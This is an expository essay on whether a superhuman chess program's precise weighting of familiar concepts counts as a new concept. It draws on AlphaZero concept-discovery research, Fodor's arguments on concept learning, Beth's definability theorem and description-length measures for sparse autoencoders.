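# When a precise weighting of familiar concepts counts as a new concept

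## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Computer programs play chess and Go better than any person does, and researchers who study these programs disagree about why. Some think the strongest systems have formed concepts that people lack. Others think the systems use ideas people already have but weight them more accurately in each case. A system that acts on a precise numerical weighting of familiar ideas seems to fit both descriptions. Whether that weighting is a new concept or a skilled use of old ones depends partly on what counts as a concept.

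Chess players have argued over a real instance. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for concepts missing from human play and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The blogger jk_182 described an earlier version of that work in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* (2024), a post on the chess site Lichess. The post shows two positions that supposedly share one of the concepts, and a diagram that links this concept strongly to two ideas every club player knows, recapturing and having more space. In the post's forum thread, a reader, CheckRaiseMate, could find no common theme in the two positions and asked what the concept was. jk_182 replied that it was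 not one of the human concepts, but "kind of a mixture of all these easier concepts".

CheckRaiseMate wanted an idea that nobody counts as a core chess concept today but that makes sense to players once they see it, and thought this was nothing like that. CheckRaiseMate then asked whether something "impossible to articulate" is really a concept or a random heap of information inside the network. jk_182 pointed out that the known concepts alone fill more than three pages of the paper's appendix, so a new one would probably be hard to put into words, and suggested that this might be "different concepts playing together". Another reader objected that if the concepts are purely quantitative, a matter of correlated weights, then it is meaningless to tell a player that he goes wrong in positions of that kind.

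CheckRaiseMate's question contains two complaints. One is that nobody can say what the concept is, and the other is that the concept has no unity. The second can hold even when the first doesn't, because somebody could write down the exact weight of each familiar concept in a blend and a player could still see no unifying idea in it.

### An invented example

The following rule is made up for illustration, and no real program uses these numbers. Suppose a program judges a chess position, from White's side, like this:

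score = 1.0 × material + 0.3 × space − 0.5 × king exposure

Material is the value of White's pieces minus the value of Black's, counted in pawns. Space is the number of squares White controls in Black's half of the board, minus the number Black controls in White's. King exposure is the number of undefended squares around White's king, minus the same count for Black's. Each of these three quantities is a *concept score*: it measures how much of a familiar concept a position has. The numbers 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5 are *weights*, and the total is a *weighted combination*. The three concepts stand in for the *familiar vocabulary*, the stock of concepts that people in a field can already express in words. (The real vocabulary of chess is of course much bigger.)

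Older chess engines worked in roughly this way. Stockfish 8 had a separate sub-function for each concept and combined their scores into a total, such as 0.25 for a slight White advantage or −1.48 for a big Black one, as the Chess.com article *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* explains. AlphaZero has no such sub-functions. Its network outputs a single value between −1 (certain defeat) and +1 (certain victory), with no stated steps in between, according to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, an article for chess players. If the network contains a blend of familiar concepts, researchers have to infer it.

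White must now choose between two moves. One wins a pawn but loosens the cover around White's king. The other gains a little space without taking the pawn. The table gives both moves' scores under the invented rule and under a second set of weights that a human player might use.

| Move | Material | Space | King exposure | Score with weights 1.0, 0.3, −0.5 | Score with weights 1.0, 0.1, −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
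| Win the pawn | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Gain space | 0 | +2 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

The program gains space and the human takes the pawn. Both consider the same three features of each position and differ only in the weights they give them.

The remaining terms come from geometry. A position's three concept scores, say (1, 0, 2), are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per concept. The weights (1.0, 0.3, −0.5) define an arrow in the same space. Multiplying each concept score by its weight and adding the results gives the position's overall score, which equals how far along the arrow the point lies times the arrow's length. Very different positions can lie equally far along the arrow. For example, giving up three pawns for ten points of space doesn't change the overall score, since (−3 × 1.0) + (10 × 0.3) = 0.

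A neural network does something similar with far longer lists. It turns each position into a row of numbers, its activations, and in the two layers where Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts the row has 16,384 entries. A *direction* is a line in this activation space along which researchers take the network to encode a feature: the further along the line a position falls, the more of the feature it has. Suppose that material, space and king exposure each have a direction. Adding the three together in the proportions 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5 gives a fourth direction, and reading a position along it gives the very number that the invented rule gives. The *span* of a set of directions is everything one can build from them in this way, with any weights at all. The directions for material and space span a flat sheet, and if king exposure is independent of both, its direction sticks out of the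 sheet. (Enough independent directions will span the whole space, so lying inside a span can be a very weak condition.)

The geometry gives no basis for calling the direction for material a concept and the direction for the blend a mere mixture of concepts. People have a word for material but not for the blend, and much of the dispute is about how much that matters.

All of this assumes that networks encode features along lines. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of this idea, that every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week, which no single line can capture. Many cases support the weak version, but finding a direction for one feature in one model doesn't show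 that other features or models have one. Schut and colleagues assume that concepts are linear and acknowledge that their method may miss those that aren't. The claim that a feature is a weighted combination can therefore be false.

### Three ways to outplay the rule

Suppose a second program beats the one that uses the invented rule. It might simply have better weights. In the table, changing two numbers was enough to switch the decision from taking the pawn to declining it. Anyone who knows the three concepts can follow what changed, even if nobody could have guessed the numbers.

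It might also combine the same three scores in a way that is not additive. An exposed king is in more danger when its side is cramped, because the other pieces can't get across to defend it. Suppose two points of king exposure count 0.2 against White when White has plenty of space and 3.0 when White has very little. No choice of fixed weights reproduces this, because a fixed weight gives exposure the same effect in every position. The judgement still depends only on material, space and king exposure, so two positions with the same three scores always get the same verdict. Adding a fourth column to the table, "exposure while cramped", makes the sum work again. Whether that column is a new concept or just a combination of two old ones is a smaller case of the original question.

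Or the second program might respond to something that none of the three concepts captures. For example, it might rate one position a full pawn higher than another with the same material, space and king exposure. No formula based only on those three scores can do this, because its inputs would be the same for both positions. This is a *new distinction*, a difference between cases that the familiar concepts do not capture even when taken together.

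jk_182 discusses a line from AlphaZero's analysis that comes close to a real example. Two versions of a position differ in little more than whether a black pawn stands on h6 or h7. White has the advantage when the pawn is on h6, and Black is much better when it is on h7. Material is the same in both, and space barely changes. A crude count of squares around the king might or might not pick up the difference. Yet chess players can describe it, and Schut and colleagues explain in one sentence that the pawn's advance leaves Black's king vulnerable. The distinction may be new relative to the three concepts of the example, but it is not new to chess. To show that a distinction is fully new, someone would have to show that the whole familiar vocabulary can't express it, not just these three concepts.

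### Two accounts that can share all their facts

The *new-concepts account* holds that superhuman performance comes from concepts people lack. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect the gap to widen as machines pass human ability. They describe the concepts that the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero as "alien, but learnable". Their other example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move startled expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program may have recognised a pattern that people had not thought of. They may be right, but the players' surprise is weak evidence for a new concept. A program with familiar Go concepts and unfamiliar weights would also play startling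 moves, just as following the invented rule means declining a pawn that a human takes.

Other evidence for this account has the same gap. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper based on anecdotes of machine discovery, concludes that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) invents new knowledge and does more than reproduce known play efficiently. But new knowledge need not involve new concepts. "The bishop belongs on g5 here" could be news to every grandmaster, even though they know all the concepts in it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50–65% in the deeper layers, and they call what they find there "alien". Accuracy would also fall if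 a layer kept only a weighted sum of familiar concepts, because the separate values can't be recovered from the sum alone.

The *better-use account* holds that superhuman performance comes from weighing and applying familiar concepts better. The blogger jk_182 leans this way, arguing that people often spot the relevant idea in a position but reject the right move because they overlook a critical reply later on, and that weighing ideas against each other is often harder than finding them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) offers some support by showing that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the trained network's activations, although the program never saw a human game. This is evidence that the network contains familiar concepts, but it may also use others.

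Part of jk_182's explanation belongs to neither account, because a program that looks further ahead will find better moves with the same concepts and the same weights. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They set computing power aside and, for simplicity, call both of the others "superhuman knowledge". That is harmless for teaching grandmasters, but the phrase covers both the better-use account and the new-concepts account, so finding superhuman knowledge in this sense does not show which account is right.

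The invented rule shows that the ambiguity can remain even when people agree on the facts. Suppose researchers find that a superhuman program's whole advantage lies in weighting material, space and king exposure at 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5, where the best humans play as if by 1.0, 0.1 and −0.2. Suppose also that the network represents the weighted sum as a single direction, that the program uses this direction and never the three concepts separately, and that no grandmaster can estimate the total at the board. A defender of the new-concepts account will say that the program acts on a feature no person has ever used. A defender of the better-use account will say that the feature contains only material, space and king exposure. They can agree on the weights, the wiring, every move the program will ever make, and what people can and cannot do, and still disagree about what to call a concept.

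The published positions are already close to this. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome, and they still want a new word for the concept. Their opponents could cite the same description as proof that the old words were enough.

Experiments can settle some disagreements between the two accounts. If the program also draws a distinction that the familiar vocabulary as a whole can't express, better weighing of the old concepts can't explain the moves that depend on it, and experiments can test whether such moves exist. For the pure blend, experiments can't settle the disagreement until someone says when a new weighting counts as a new concept, and there are four main proposals for this.

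On the first view, a concept is new only if it has no *explicit definition* in familiar terms, meaning a statement in the old vocabulary that can replace the new term wherever it occurs. On the second, a combination becomes a concept when naming it shortens what people have to say enough to justify the name. The third view ties novelty to human ability, so a concept is new when it lets people do something they could not do with the concepts they already had. On the fourth, novelty can be judged only relative to a chosen starting vocabulary, because a mixture in one vocabulary can be a basic term in another.

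## First view: what can be defined from familiar concepts is not new

Suppose a chess writer coins the word *poise* for the total given by the invented rule (1.0 × material + 0.3 × space − 0.5 × king exposure). Readers can now say that gaining space leaves White with more poise than winning the pawn does, but they could already have said this at greater length by spelling out the rule. Defenders of the first view conclude that the writer has added a new word to chess but not a new concept. They would also deny that a direction in AlphaZero's network is a new concept if it turned out to be a blend of familiar ideas.

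Logicians make this idea precise with two criteria for a proper definition, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Definitions* (2008). *Eliminability* requires every statement containing the new term to have an equivalent in the old vocabulary. *Conservativeness* requires that if we can prove a statement in the old vocabulary using the definition, we can also prove it without the definition. The definition of poise meets both criteria. It would fail the second if the writer also stipulated that a player with positive poise can always force a win. Together, the two stipulations would imply that a player whose material, space and king exposure add up to more than zero can force a win. This is a claim about chess in the old vocabulary, and coining a term cannot make it true.

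So the definition doesn't change the *expressive power* of chess language, the range of things people can state in it. If the program beats grandmasters because it maximises poise, then the grandmasters didn't know that positions with a higher total on this formula are better, though they already had the words to say so. This is the strongest form of the better-use account, and it doesn't depend on how strange the weights look or whether anyone could have guessed them.

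The encyclopedia entry concedes that a definition may add "a new conceptual resource", because the old language may have had no single expression that served the same purpose. The other side can use this concession. But the definition adds no new proposition, meaning a new condition that the world might or might not meet, so a defender of the first view has to hold that a concept is new only if it adds a new proposition.

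In a real network, the first view counts a feature as old only if the formula for it holds for every position that could arise. The writer's definition of poise can't be wrong, since the word had no earlier meaning, but a researcher who proposes that some direction in a network is the blend could be mistaken. The encyclopedia entry separates definitions with no actual counterexamples from definitions with no possible ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" belongs to the first, weaker class, and so does a formula that fits every position in a researcher's sample but fails on the next one.

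### Fodor's argument about learning

The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion by asking how anyone could learn a concept. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces three versions of his argument, starting with the one in his book *The Language of Thought* (1975).

Fodor held that people learn by testing hypotheses. In a typical experiment, people see objects of various shapes, colours and sizes and have to work out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. The learner tries out combinations of ideas such as *small*, *red* and *circle* until one fits the examples. But to test the hypothesis that daxes are the small or red things, the learner must already be able to think "small or red". The experiment changes what the learner believes about the word "dax", but not what they are able to think. If the learner lacks a *primitive*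 concept, one that no combination of other concepts expresses, they can't even state the right hypothesis. Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than the one they already think in. Rule and Piantadosi compare this with programming, where no code written in Python lets Python express something it could not express before.

On this view, the same argument applies to numerical weights. A neural network's design determines in advance which weights it could have, and training only selects among them. On this reasoning, a chess player who raises the weight of space from 0.1 to 0.3 has changed a belief about how much space matters.

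Fodor later dropped the distinction between primitive and combined concepts. At the Cognitive Science Society's symposium *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he argued that anyone who can think about a property has the concept of it. On this view, anyone who can test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men can think about unmarried men, and so already has the concept *bachelor*. By 2008 he was calling the notion of concept learning confused.

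Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer with the example of a dancer who missed the class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant. She watches the others, builds up the sequence of moves in her mind, corrects it and watches again. Eventually she notices the one move she had left out. She then knows what the full sequence must be, although she has not yet put it together as one thought. Her evidence was complete before she had the concept, so the learning was not circular. Margolis and Laurence think the same holds for learning a chess strategy. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, defends hypothesis testing differently. Some learners produce their hypotheses at random. As Rule and Piantadosi explain the argument, such a learner can't reliably return to a hypothesis until it has come up once and received a label, so a learner may be able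 to reach a hypothesis without yet possessing it.

These replies make a good case that people can learn combined concepts, but they don't refute the 1975 claim about expressive power. The dancer gains a concept she lacked, yet she could already describe every move in it.

The expressive-power claim covers too much. Before any training, AlphaZero's network could already take on every setting of weights that it would later reach. By Fodor's reasoning, it therefore learned no concepts, so his argument gives us no way to distinguish a familiar concept like king safety from an alien one. A similar problem arises for people. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are *Turing-universal*, meaning that they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If so, people can't gain expressive power, and a test that requires such a gain would count no concept as new to anyone, not even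 *mortgage* or *carburettor* when someone first thought of them.

### Proving that no definition exists

On a more precise version of the first view, a term counts as new only if it can't be defined in a fixed, limited vocabulary. Failing to find a definition is little proof that none exists, since a cleverer person might find one. In 1900, the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to prove that a term can't be defined in a given vocabulary.

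Padoa's method starts with an old vocabulary and a set of statements about how the new term behaves. One then looks for two situations in which all those statements are true and every old term has the same value, but the new term has different values. A single such pair is enough to show that the new term can't be defined from the old ones, because a definition would give it the same value in both situations.

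The candidate concept "White can give checkmate on this move" cannot be defined from material, space and king exposure. Suppose White is to move and has a mating move. If it were Black's turn instead, the candidate would be false, but all three scores would be the same because they depend only on where the pieces stand. No formula in the three concepts can distinguish these two cases, so the candidate is a new distinction relative to them.

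Padoa's method proves that a term has no definition. The converse, that a term has a definition whenever no such pair exists, is true in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some" applied to individual things. nLab's *Beth definability theorem* credits the first proof to Evert Willem Beth in 1953, after Alfred Tarski had treated a related logic in 1935. By Beth's theorem, if a set of first-order statements leaves the new term only one possible value once the old terms have theirs, then a single finite formula in the old vocabulary explicitly defines the new term. The Stanford entry adds that this holds even for an infinite set of statements, but fails in second-order logic, where one can also generalise over sets of things.

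This result helps the first view because it connects two ideas that might have been independent. If a term never distinguishes between cases that are alike in the old terms, it can be defined using those terms.

However, the theorem fails when only finite structures count, as the encyclopedia article *Beth definability* notes. Suppose the first square in a row is dark and neighbouring squares always differ in colour. If the row is finite, the order of the squares determines which ones are dark, so no Padoa pair exists. Yet no single first-order formula that mentions only the order of the squares picks out the dark ones on finite rows of every length. Beth's theorem holds when infinite rows are included because such a row can contain a stretch that no finite number of steps from the first square reaches. Swapping the two colours in that stretch gives the missing pair.

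Van Benthem, ten Cate and Yang (2026) point out that Beth's theorem still holds for modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", when only finite structures are considered. In first-order logic, though, the old concepts of a finite game can settle a new one even when no single formula in the old concepts defines it for boards of all sizes. On one row of eight squares, such a formula is easy to give, because the dark squares are the first, third, fifth and seventh. That easy answer causes a different problem for the first view, discussed below.

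### Whether a definition may contain weights

Ordinary logic has no operation that takes three tenths of one concept and subtracts half of another. Someone could therefore object that poise can't be defined in familiar terms, because a definition may use "and", "or" and "not" but not numerical weights.

Logicians have built systems without this restriction. Ben Yaacov and Usvyatsov (2008), in *Continuous first order logic and local stability*, replace the two values true and false with all the numbers from 0 to 1, where 0 means true. In place of "and", "or" and "not", any continuous function (one whose output doesn't jump when its inputs change slightly) can in principle serve as a connective. Allowing all of them would produce uncountably many formulas, so they use only three: subtracting from 1, halving, and subtracting one value from another, replacing any negative result with 0. Formulas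 built from these three can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

Repeated halving can approximate a weight of 0.3. Halving a score twice gives 1/4 of it, five times gives 1/32, and six times gives 1/64, which together make 0.296875 of the score. Adding 1/512 and 1/1024 brings the total to about 0.2998. If we rescale the chess scores to lie between 0 and 1, we can approximate poise this way to any accuracy, but a more exact weight requires a longer formula. In the version of the logic that appears in *Definably amenable groups in Continuous logic* (2022), the formula is short, because any uniformly continuous function of formulas is itself a formula, and a weighted sum is such a function.

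Beth's theorem also holds in continuous logic. *The model theory of metric lattices* (2025) restates it for this logic and notes that it matters even more there. A definable quantity in continuous logic may be only the limit of a series of formulas, and such limits are hard to recognise directly.

So a definition can use real-valued weights, but it is less clear whether they belong to the familiar vocabulary of chess. The usual numerical versions of "and" and "or" take the larger or the smaller of two values, and "not" subtracts from 1. Someone who starts from the scores 0.2 and 0.8 and uses only these operations can only get 0.2 or 0.8, so even a plain average, 0.5, is out of reach. Chess players do trade one advantage against another, and they count a rook as five pawns. This suggests that they have some weighing operation, but not necessarily one fine enough to distinguish a weight of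 0.3 from one of 0.29.

A defined term has also proved useful in mathematics. *Modular functionals and perturbations of Nakano spaces* (2008) uses Beth's theorem to prove that a quantity attached to the elements of certain function spaces is definable from the rest of the structure, and concludes that naming it "does not add structure". For one class of these spaces, though, naming the quantity makes it possible to rewrite every statement without "for every" or "there is". Some statements cannot be rewritten this way without the name. A defender of the first view can accept this and say that the gain is one of convenience.

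### Three meanings of "not derivable"

Psychologists met the same problem in the study of vision. Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut claimed that people who learn to sort objects into categories can create visual features that are not derivable from the ones they had. In their commentary *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, Hummel and Kellman (1998) asked what "derivable" means. They saw that the claim mattered because, if the new features are only combinations of old ones, or "simple weighted sums", a sceptic who holds the first view can describe the learning as mere selecting and weighting.

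In the most literal sense, a feature is not derivable if nothing can compute it from the existing ones. Hummel and Kellman call this absurd, because the visual system has to compute every feature from what early vision supplies. AlphaZero's network likewise computes everything from the board, so nothing inside it could be new in this sense.

A weaker meaning is that the feature is not a weighted sum of existing ones. The textbook example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A well-known instance in chess is having the kings on opposite wings, which lets each player advance pawns against the enemy king without exposing their own. Let *a* be 1 if White's king is on the kingside and 0 if it is on the queenside, and let *b* be the same for Black. The kings are on opposite wings when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1.

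Suppose that some weights, *v* for *a* and *w* for *b*, gave a total above a threshold *t* in just those cases. With only White's king on the kingside the total is *v*, so *v* must exceed *t*. By the same reasoning *w* must exceed *t*. With neither king there the total is 0, so *t* can't be below 0. But with both kings there the total is *v* + *w*, which is more than twice *t* and therefore above the threshold, when it should not be. No weights work. (Asking for totals below the threshold instead only flips the signs.)

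Yet "one or the other but not both" defines the feature in a few plain words, and every club player understands it. Networks with several layers and non-linear units routinely compute such features, so Hummel and Kellman would find this kind of novelty interesting but not very surprising. So the fact that a feature is not a weighted sum is poor evidence that it is new to people.

In the remaining meaning, which they find most interesting, a feature might be computable from the existing ones but not definable in terms of them. Their example is *square*. Some process in the visual system recognizes a square from points of light on the retina, but no combination of particular active points, however many "ands" and "ors" it contains, defines a square. A pattern that has never occurred before may still be a square, and many properties of any given pattern, such as its position on the retina, are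 irrelevant to whether it is one.

This seems right about squares, but it is not quite an argument about definability. On a tiny retina of 8 by 8 cells, each on or off, there are 204 filled, upright squares on an empty background, from the 64 single cells to the one that fills the grid. A list of these 204 patterns joined by "or" picks out exactly the squares. The objection to the list is that it doesn't show what the patterns have in common and doesn't extend to a 9 by 9 grid, which has 285 squares. A real definition requires operations such as comparing the lengths of two sides. Hummel and Kellman's claim of undefinability holds only if definitions are restricted to "and" and "or" over single points and lists are also ruled out.

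### How to define anything

Chess is finite too, and the list causes a more serious problem there. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, about 2 × 10⁷¹. Including whose turn it is and who may still castle adds only finitely many cases. Every player can describe any single position by saying which piece is on which square.

Any feature that a program might detect in a position, however alien, applies to some of these positions and not to others. We can define it explicitly, in words that beginners know, by describing each position to which it applies and joining the descriptions with "or". This works because the ordinary connectives are enough to write any true-or-false function of finitely many true-or-false inputs, a general fact that Ben Yaacov and Usvyatsov mention in passing. If the feature comes in degrees, we can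 attach a number to each position on the list. The definition satisfies eliminability and conservativeness just as well as the definition of poise does.

Padoa's method fails at the same point. It needs two positions that agree on the whole old vocabulary, but no two different arrangements agree if that vocabulary includes statements such as "there is a white knight on f3". CheckRaiseMate asked on Lichess what AlphaZero's supposed concept was. A complete answer could in principle have been given as a list too long for anyone to store, and on an unrestricted first view, that list would have shown that the concept wasn't new.

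Weighted sums alone lead to a similar result, because any *d* independent directions in a space of *d* dimensions span the whole space. In an invented two-dimensional example, a feature lies along the direction (0.2, 0.9), and we try to build it from two vocabularies, one sensible and one silly.

| Vocabulary | Directions | Weights that give (0.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Space; king exposure | (1, 1); (1, −1) | 0.55; −0.35 |
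| White pawns on dark squares; knights on the edge of the board | (3, 1); (1, 2) | −0.1; 0.5 |

Both recipes are exact. Any two directions that don't lie along the same line would also give an exact recipe for this target, or for any other. So we learn nothing here about what the feature is from the fact that it lies in the span of the familiar concepts.

In a real network, this depends on the size of the vocabulary. The layers Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 dimensions, and a hundred concepts span at most a hundred of them. A random direction would on average have only about 0.6% of its squared length inside that span, so finding a feature wholly inside it would be a real discovery. But the vocabulary is easy to enlarge. There are 768 statements like "there is a white knight on f3", and nearly 300,000 pairs of them, only a small share of which are impossible. If the network has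 directions for these pairs and 16,384 of those directions are independent, every direction in the layer is a weighted combination of things any player can say.

### Putting limits on definitions

Defenders of the first view can reply that neither a list of 10⁷¹ positions nor a sum of 16,384 odd pairs is a definition, because a definition must either be short enough to use or use only operations that people recognise. Most people who find the view attractive probably had some such limit in mind. But adding either limit means giving up part of the original argument.

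Definitions can add expressive power when the length of a thought is limited. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine no more than five symbols at once, so it cannot have a thought that needs six basic concepts. If it groups the concepts into two sets of three and names each set, the thought takes only two symbols and the mind can have it. Each name has a short, proper definition, but it cannot always be eliminated, because replacing both names with their definitions produces a string of six symbols, which is too long for this mind to think. The names are therefore new by the first view's own criterion. According to Rule and Piantadosi, Fodor knew about such cases and set them aside because he was interested in minds with unlimited resources, which grandmasters playing against a clock do not have.

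If a blend of three concepts counts as old and a list of every position doesn't, there must also be a cut-off between them, and the logic of definition doesn't supply one. One could set it by how much people can keep in mind, or by whether a name saves enough words to be worth learning. Either way, whether a concept is new no longer depends only on whether it can be defined from familiar ones.

Limiting the operations causes a similar problem. If we allow only weighted sums, "the kings are on opposite wings" becomes a new concept, which no chess player would accept. If we allow only the numerical versions of "and", "or" and "not", poise becomes new. If we allow both kinds of operation, neither is new. The same problem arises in logic. *Epimorphisms in cylindric algebras and definability in finite variable logic* (Andréka, Comer and colleagues, 2008) studies versions of first-order logic that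 have only a fixed number of variables, the placeholders such as *x* and *y* that stand for things. Beth's theorem fails in these logics when there are at least two variables and the situations contain at least two more things than there are variables. The old terms can then completely determine a new term that the restricted language cannot define. Someone who restricts the operations has to call such a term new, even though it draws no distinction that the old terms don't already draw.

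A Padoa pair, two positions that agree on every concept in the chosen vocabulary but differ in the candidate, rules out a definition of any length and with any operations. No such pair can exist for a pure blend such as poise, whatever its weights, because equal scores always give equal totals. A limit on length or operations can still make a blend count as new, but only because of what people using the definition can say or compute, not because the blend responds to something their concepts miss.

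## Second view: a combination becomes a concept when it is worth naming

The second view makes length the test, because a definition too long for anyone to write down doesn't help a player. A combination of familiar ideas becomes a concept when people need it often enough, and it takes long enough to describe each time, to make a name worth having.

*Description length* is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to state something in a given language. The *conditional complexity* of a candidate c, written K(c | familiar vocabulary), is the length of the shortest description of c for someone who already knows the familiar vocabulary.

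### The cost of a recipe and the saving from a name

Suppose chess players share 1,000 familiar concepts, and a program relies on a weighted sum of ten of them. Picking one concept out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no choices can separate 1,024 options. Ten picks would take about 100 bits, but their order doesn't affect the sum, and ignoring it removes about 22, leaving 78. If each weight has 256 possible values, it takes 8 bits, so the ten weights take another 80, though how many bits each weight needs is an empirical matter. Describing the whole combination therefore takes about 158 bits.

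A name for the blend adds one word to a vocabulary of about 1,000, so each use takes about 10 bits. Someone also has to explain the name once, which takes the full 158 bits.

| Times used | Bits if players spell out the recipe each time | Bits if they explain it once and then use the name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 168 |
| 2 | 316 | 178 |
| 10 | 1,580 | 258 |

The name pays for itself from the second use.

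The saving from naming a blend depends on how often the name is used, not just on the length of the recipe. The recipe for the ten-concept blend takes 158 bits even if nobody ever needs the blend, and a random ten-concept blend takes as many bits to state as the most valuable one in chess. *Poise*, the invented blend of material, space and king exposure, has a recipe of only about 51 bits, but using its name a hundred times would save roughly 4,000 bits, while using a name for the ten-concept blend twice would save 138.

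Counting bits separates cases that the first view treats alike. Under an unrestricted first view, a sum of 16,384 pairs of piece placements counts as a definition, just as a 158-bit recipe does. But at 8 bits per weight, the sum's weights alone would take 131,072 bits.

### Nearly every recipe used twice qualifies

The saving test is far too easy to pass. A coach who twice mentions "the rook endgame that Anna lost on Tuesday" could save words by calling it "the Anna", but nobody would say chess had gained a concept.

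The table leaves out the fact that each added word makes every other word take slightly more bits, since speakers have more options to choose between. With 1,000 concepts the increase is about 0.0014 bits per word, so about 96,000 other words would use up the 138 bits saved by using the name twice. But an efficient language gives rare words longer labels, which nearly eliminates this increase. A blend that comes up twice in a million words could have a label of about 19 bits. Two uses plus the explanation would then total about 200 bits, still well below the 316 needed without a name.

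A more natural repair is to count the effort of learning and remembering the word. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how definitions work in mathematics, gives limited storage as a reason to ration them. If learning a word takes as much effort as communicating 10,000 bits, the ten-concept blend needs 69 uses before naming it is worthwhile. That sounds more sensible, but the result depends on the 10,000 figure, which would have to come from facts about human memory rather than the theory of description length. The figure would also differ between people, so the same blend could be a concept for a professional who meets it weekly but not for an amateur who meets it twice a year.

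One could instead exclude trivial combinations by requiring a minimum recipe length. With a cut-off of 100 bits, a blend of six concepts at 8 bits per weight (98 bits) would not count as new, but a blend of seven (113 bits) would. Rounding the weights of the ten-concept blend to 2 bits each shortens its recipe to 98 bits, so it would no longer count as new. A length requirement alone also favours arbitrary blends, which tend to have long recipes.

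In the most defensible version of this view, a combination is worth naming only if its recipe takes a lot of words to state and people need it often. This rules out "the Anna" and random blends. Whether a combination is a concept is then a matter of degree, with no point at which it becomes one. I don't think this is much of a problem for the second view, since people also add words to their languages without a sharp rule.

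### Short in which language?

The length of a recipe depends on the language it is written in. The standard reassurance is the *invariance theorem*. If two languages can each express every computation, the lengths of a thing's shortest descriptions in them differ by at most a fixed constant, whatever the thing is. This is because putting a translation program in front of a description in one language turns it into a description in the other, and the constant is the length of that program.

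A translator of 10,000 bits hardly matters for an object that takes a billion bits to describe, but it is more than sixty times as long as a recipe of 158 bits. The theorem therefore barely constrains the cases here. Somebody could design a language, consistent with the theorem, in which the blend is a basic word of 10 bits and king safety needs a long recipe.

A language can be rigged to give a few chosen blends short descriptions, but not blends in general, because any language has a limited number of short descriptions. In any language fixed in advance, at most about one in a million of the possible ten-concept blends can have a description more than 20 bits shorter than 158 bits. A short description of a particular blend is therefore weak evidence unless the language was fixed before anyone looked at the blend.

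No general procedure computes K either. The 158 bits are an upper limit on K, and a blend whose ten weights were all equal would have a much shorter recipe.

### Shortest descriptions of a neural network

Researchers who study networks avoid these problems by fixing a language and comparing descriptions within it. They usually use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. With a bigger dictionary, each input needs fewer features, and if sparsity were the only goal, the best dictionary would have a separate entry for every input. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) instead proposes choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description.

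Their formula for the number of bits has the same form as the recipe calculation. It adds the bits for one value to the bits for naming one feature, then multiplies by the number of active features. (Ten concepts from 1,000 at 8 bits come to 180 here instead of 158, because the formula also counts the bits that record their order.) For the language model GPT-2, a typical dictionary has 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active at a time. At 7 bits per value, that makes 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending all 768 raw activations takes 5,376 bits, but keeps detail that the dictionary loses. For a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits. That looks like a slip, since their own formula gives about 2,006, but even that is more than 1,405.

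They also work out when a combination of two features is worth its own entry. In a chess example with invented figures, White has a strong knight in 10% of positions, and Black has a bad bishop (one stuck behind its own pawns) in 10%. Two separate entries take 0.94 bits per position. The alternative is three entries: knight only, bishop only, and both together. If the two features coincide only by chance, in 1% of positions, the three entries take 0.95 bits, so the combination isn't worth adding. If they coincide in 8% of positions, the three entries need only 0.69 bits, so the combination is worth adding.

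So a short combination is worth naming only when its parts occur together much more often than they would by chance. This is also why the ten-concept blend passed the saving test so easily. The same 158-bit recipe would almost never occur twice by chance, so even one repetition is far more than expected.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries that reproduced the images equally well, the one with the shortest description contained pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower dictionaries contained small fragments, and wider ones contained something close to whole digits. The test was small and used simple images, but a person might also pick these strokes as the entries.

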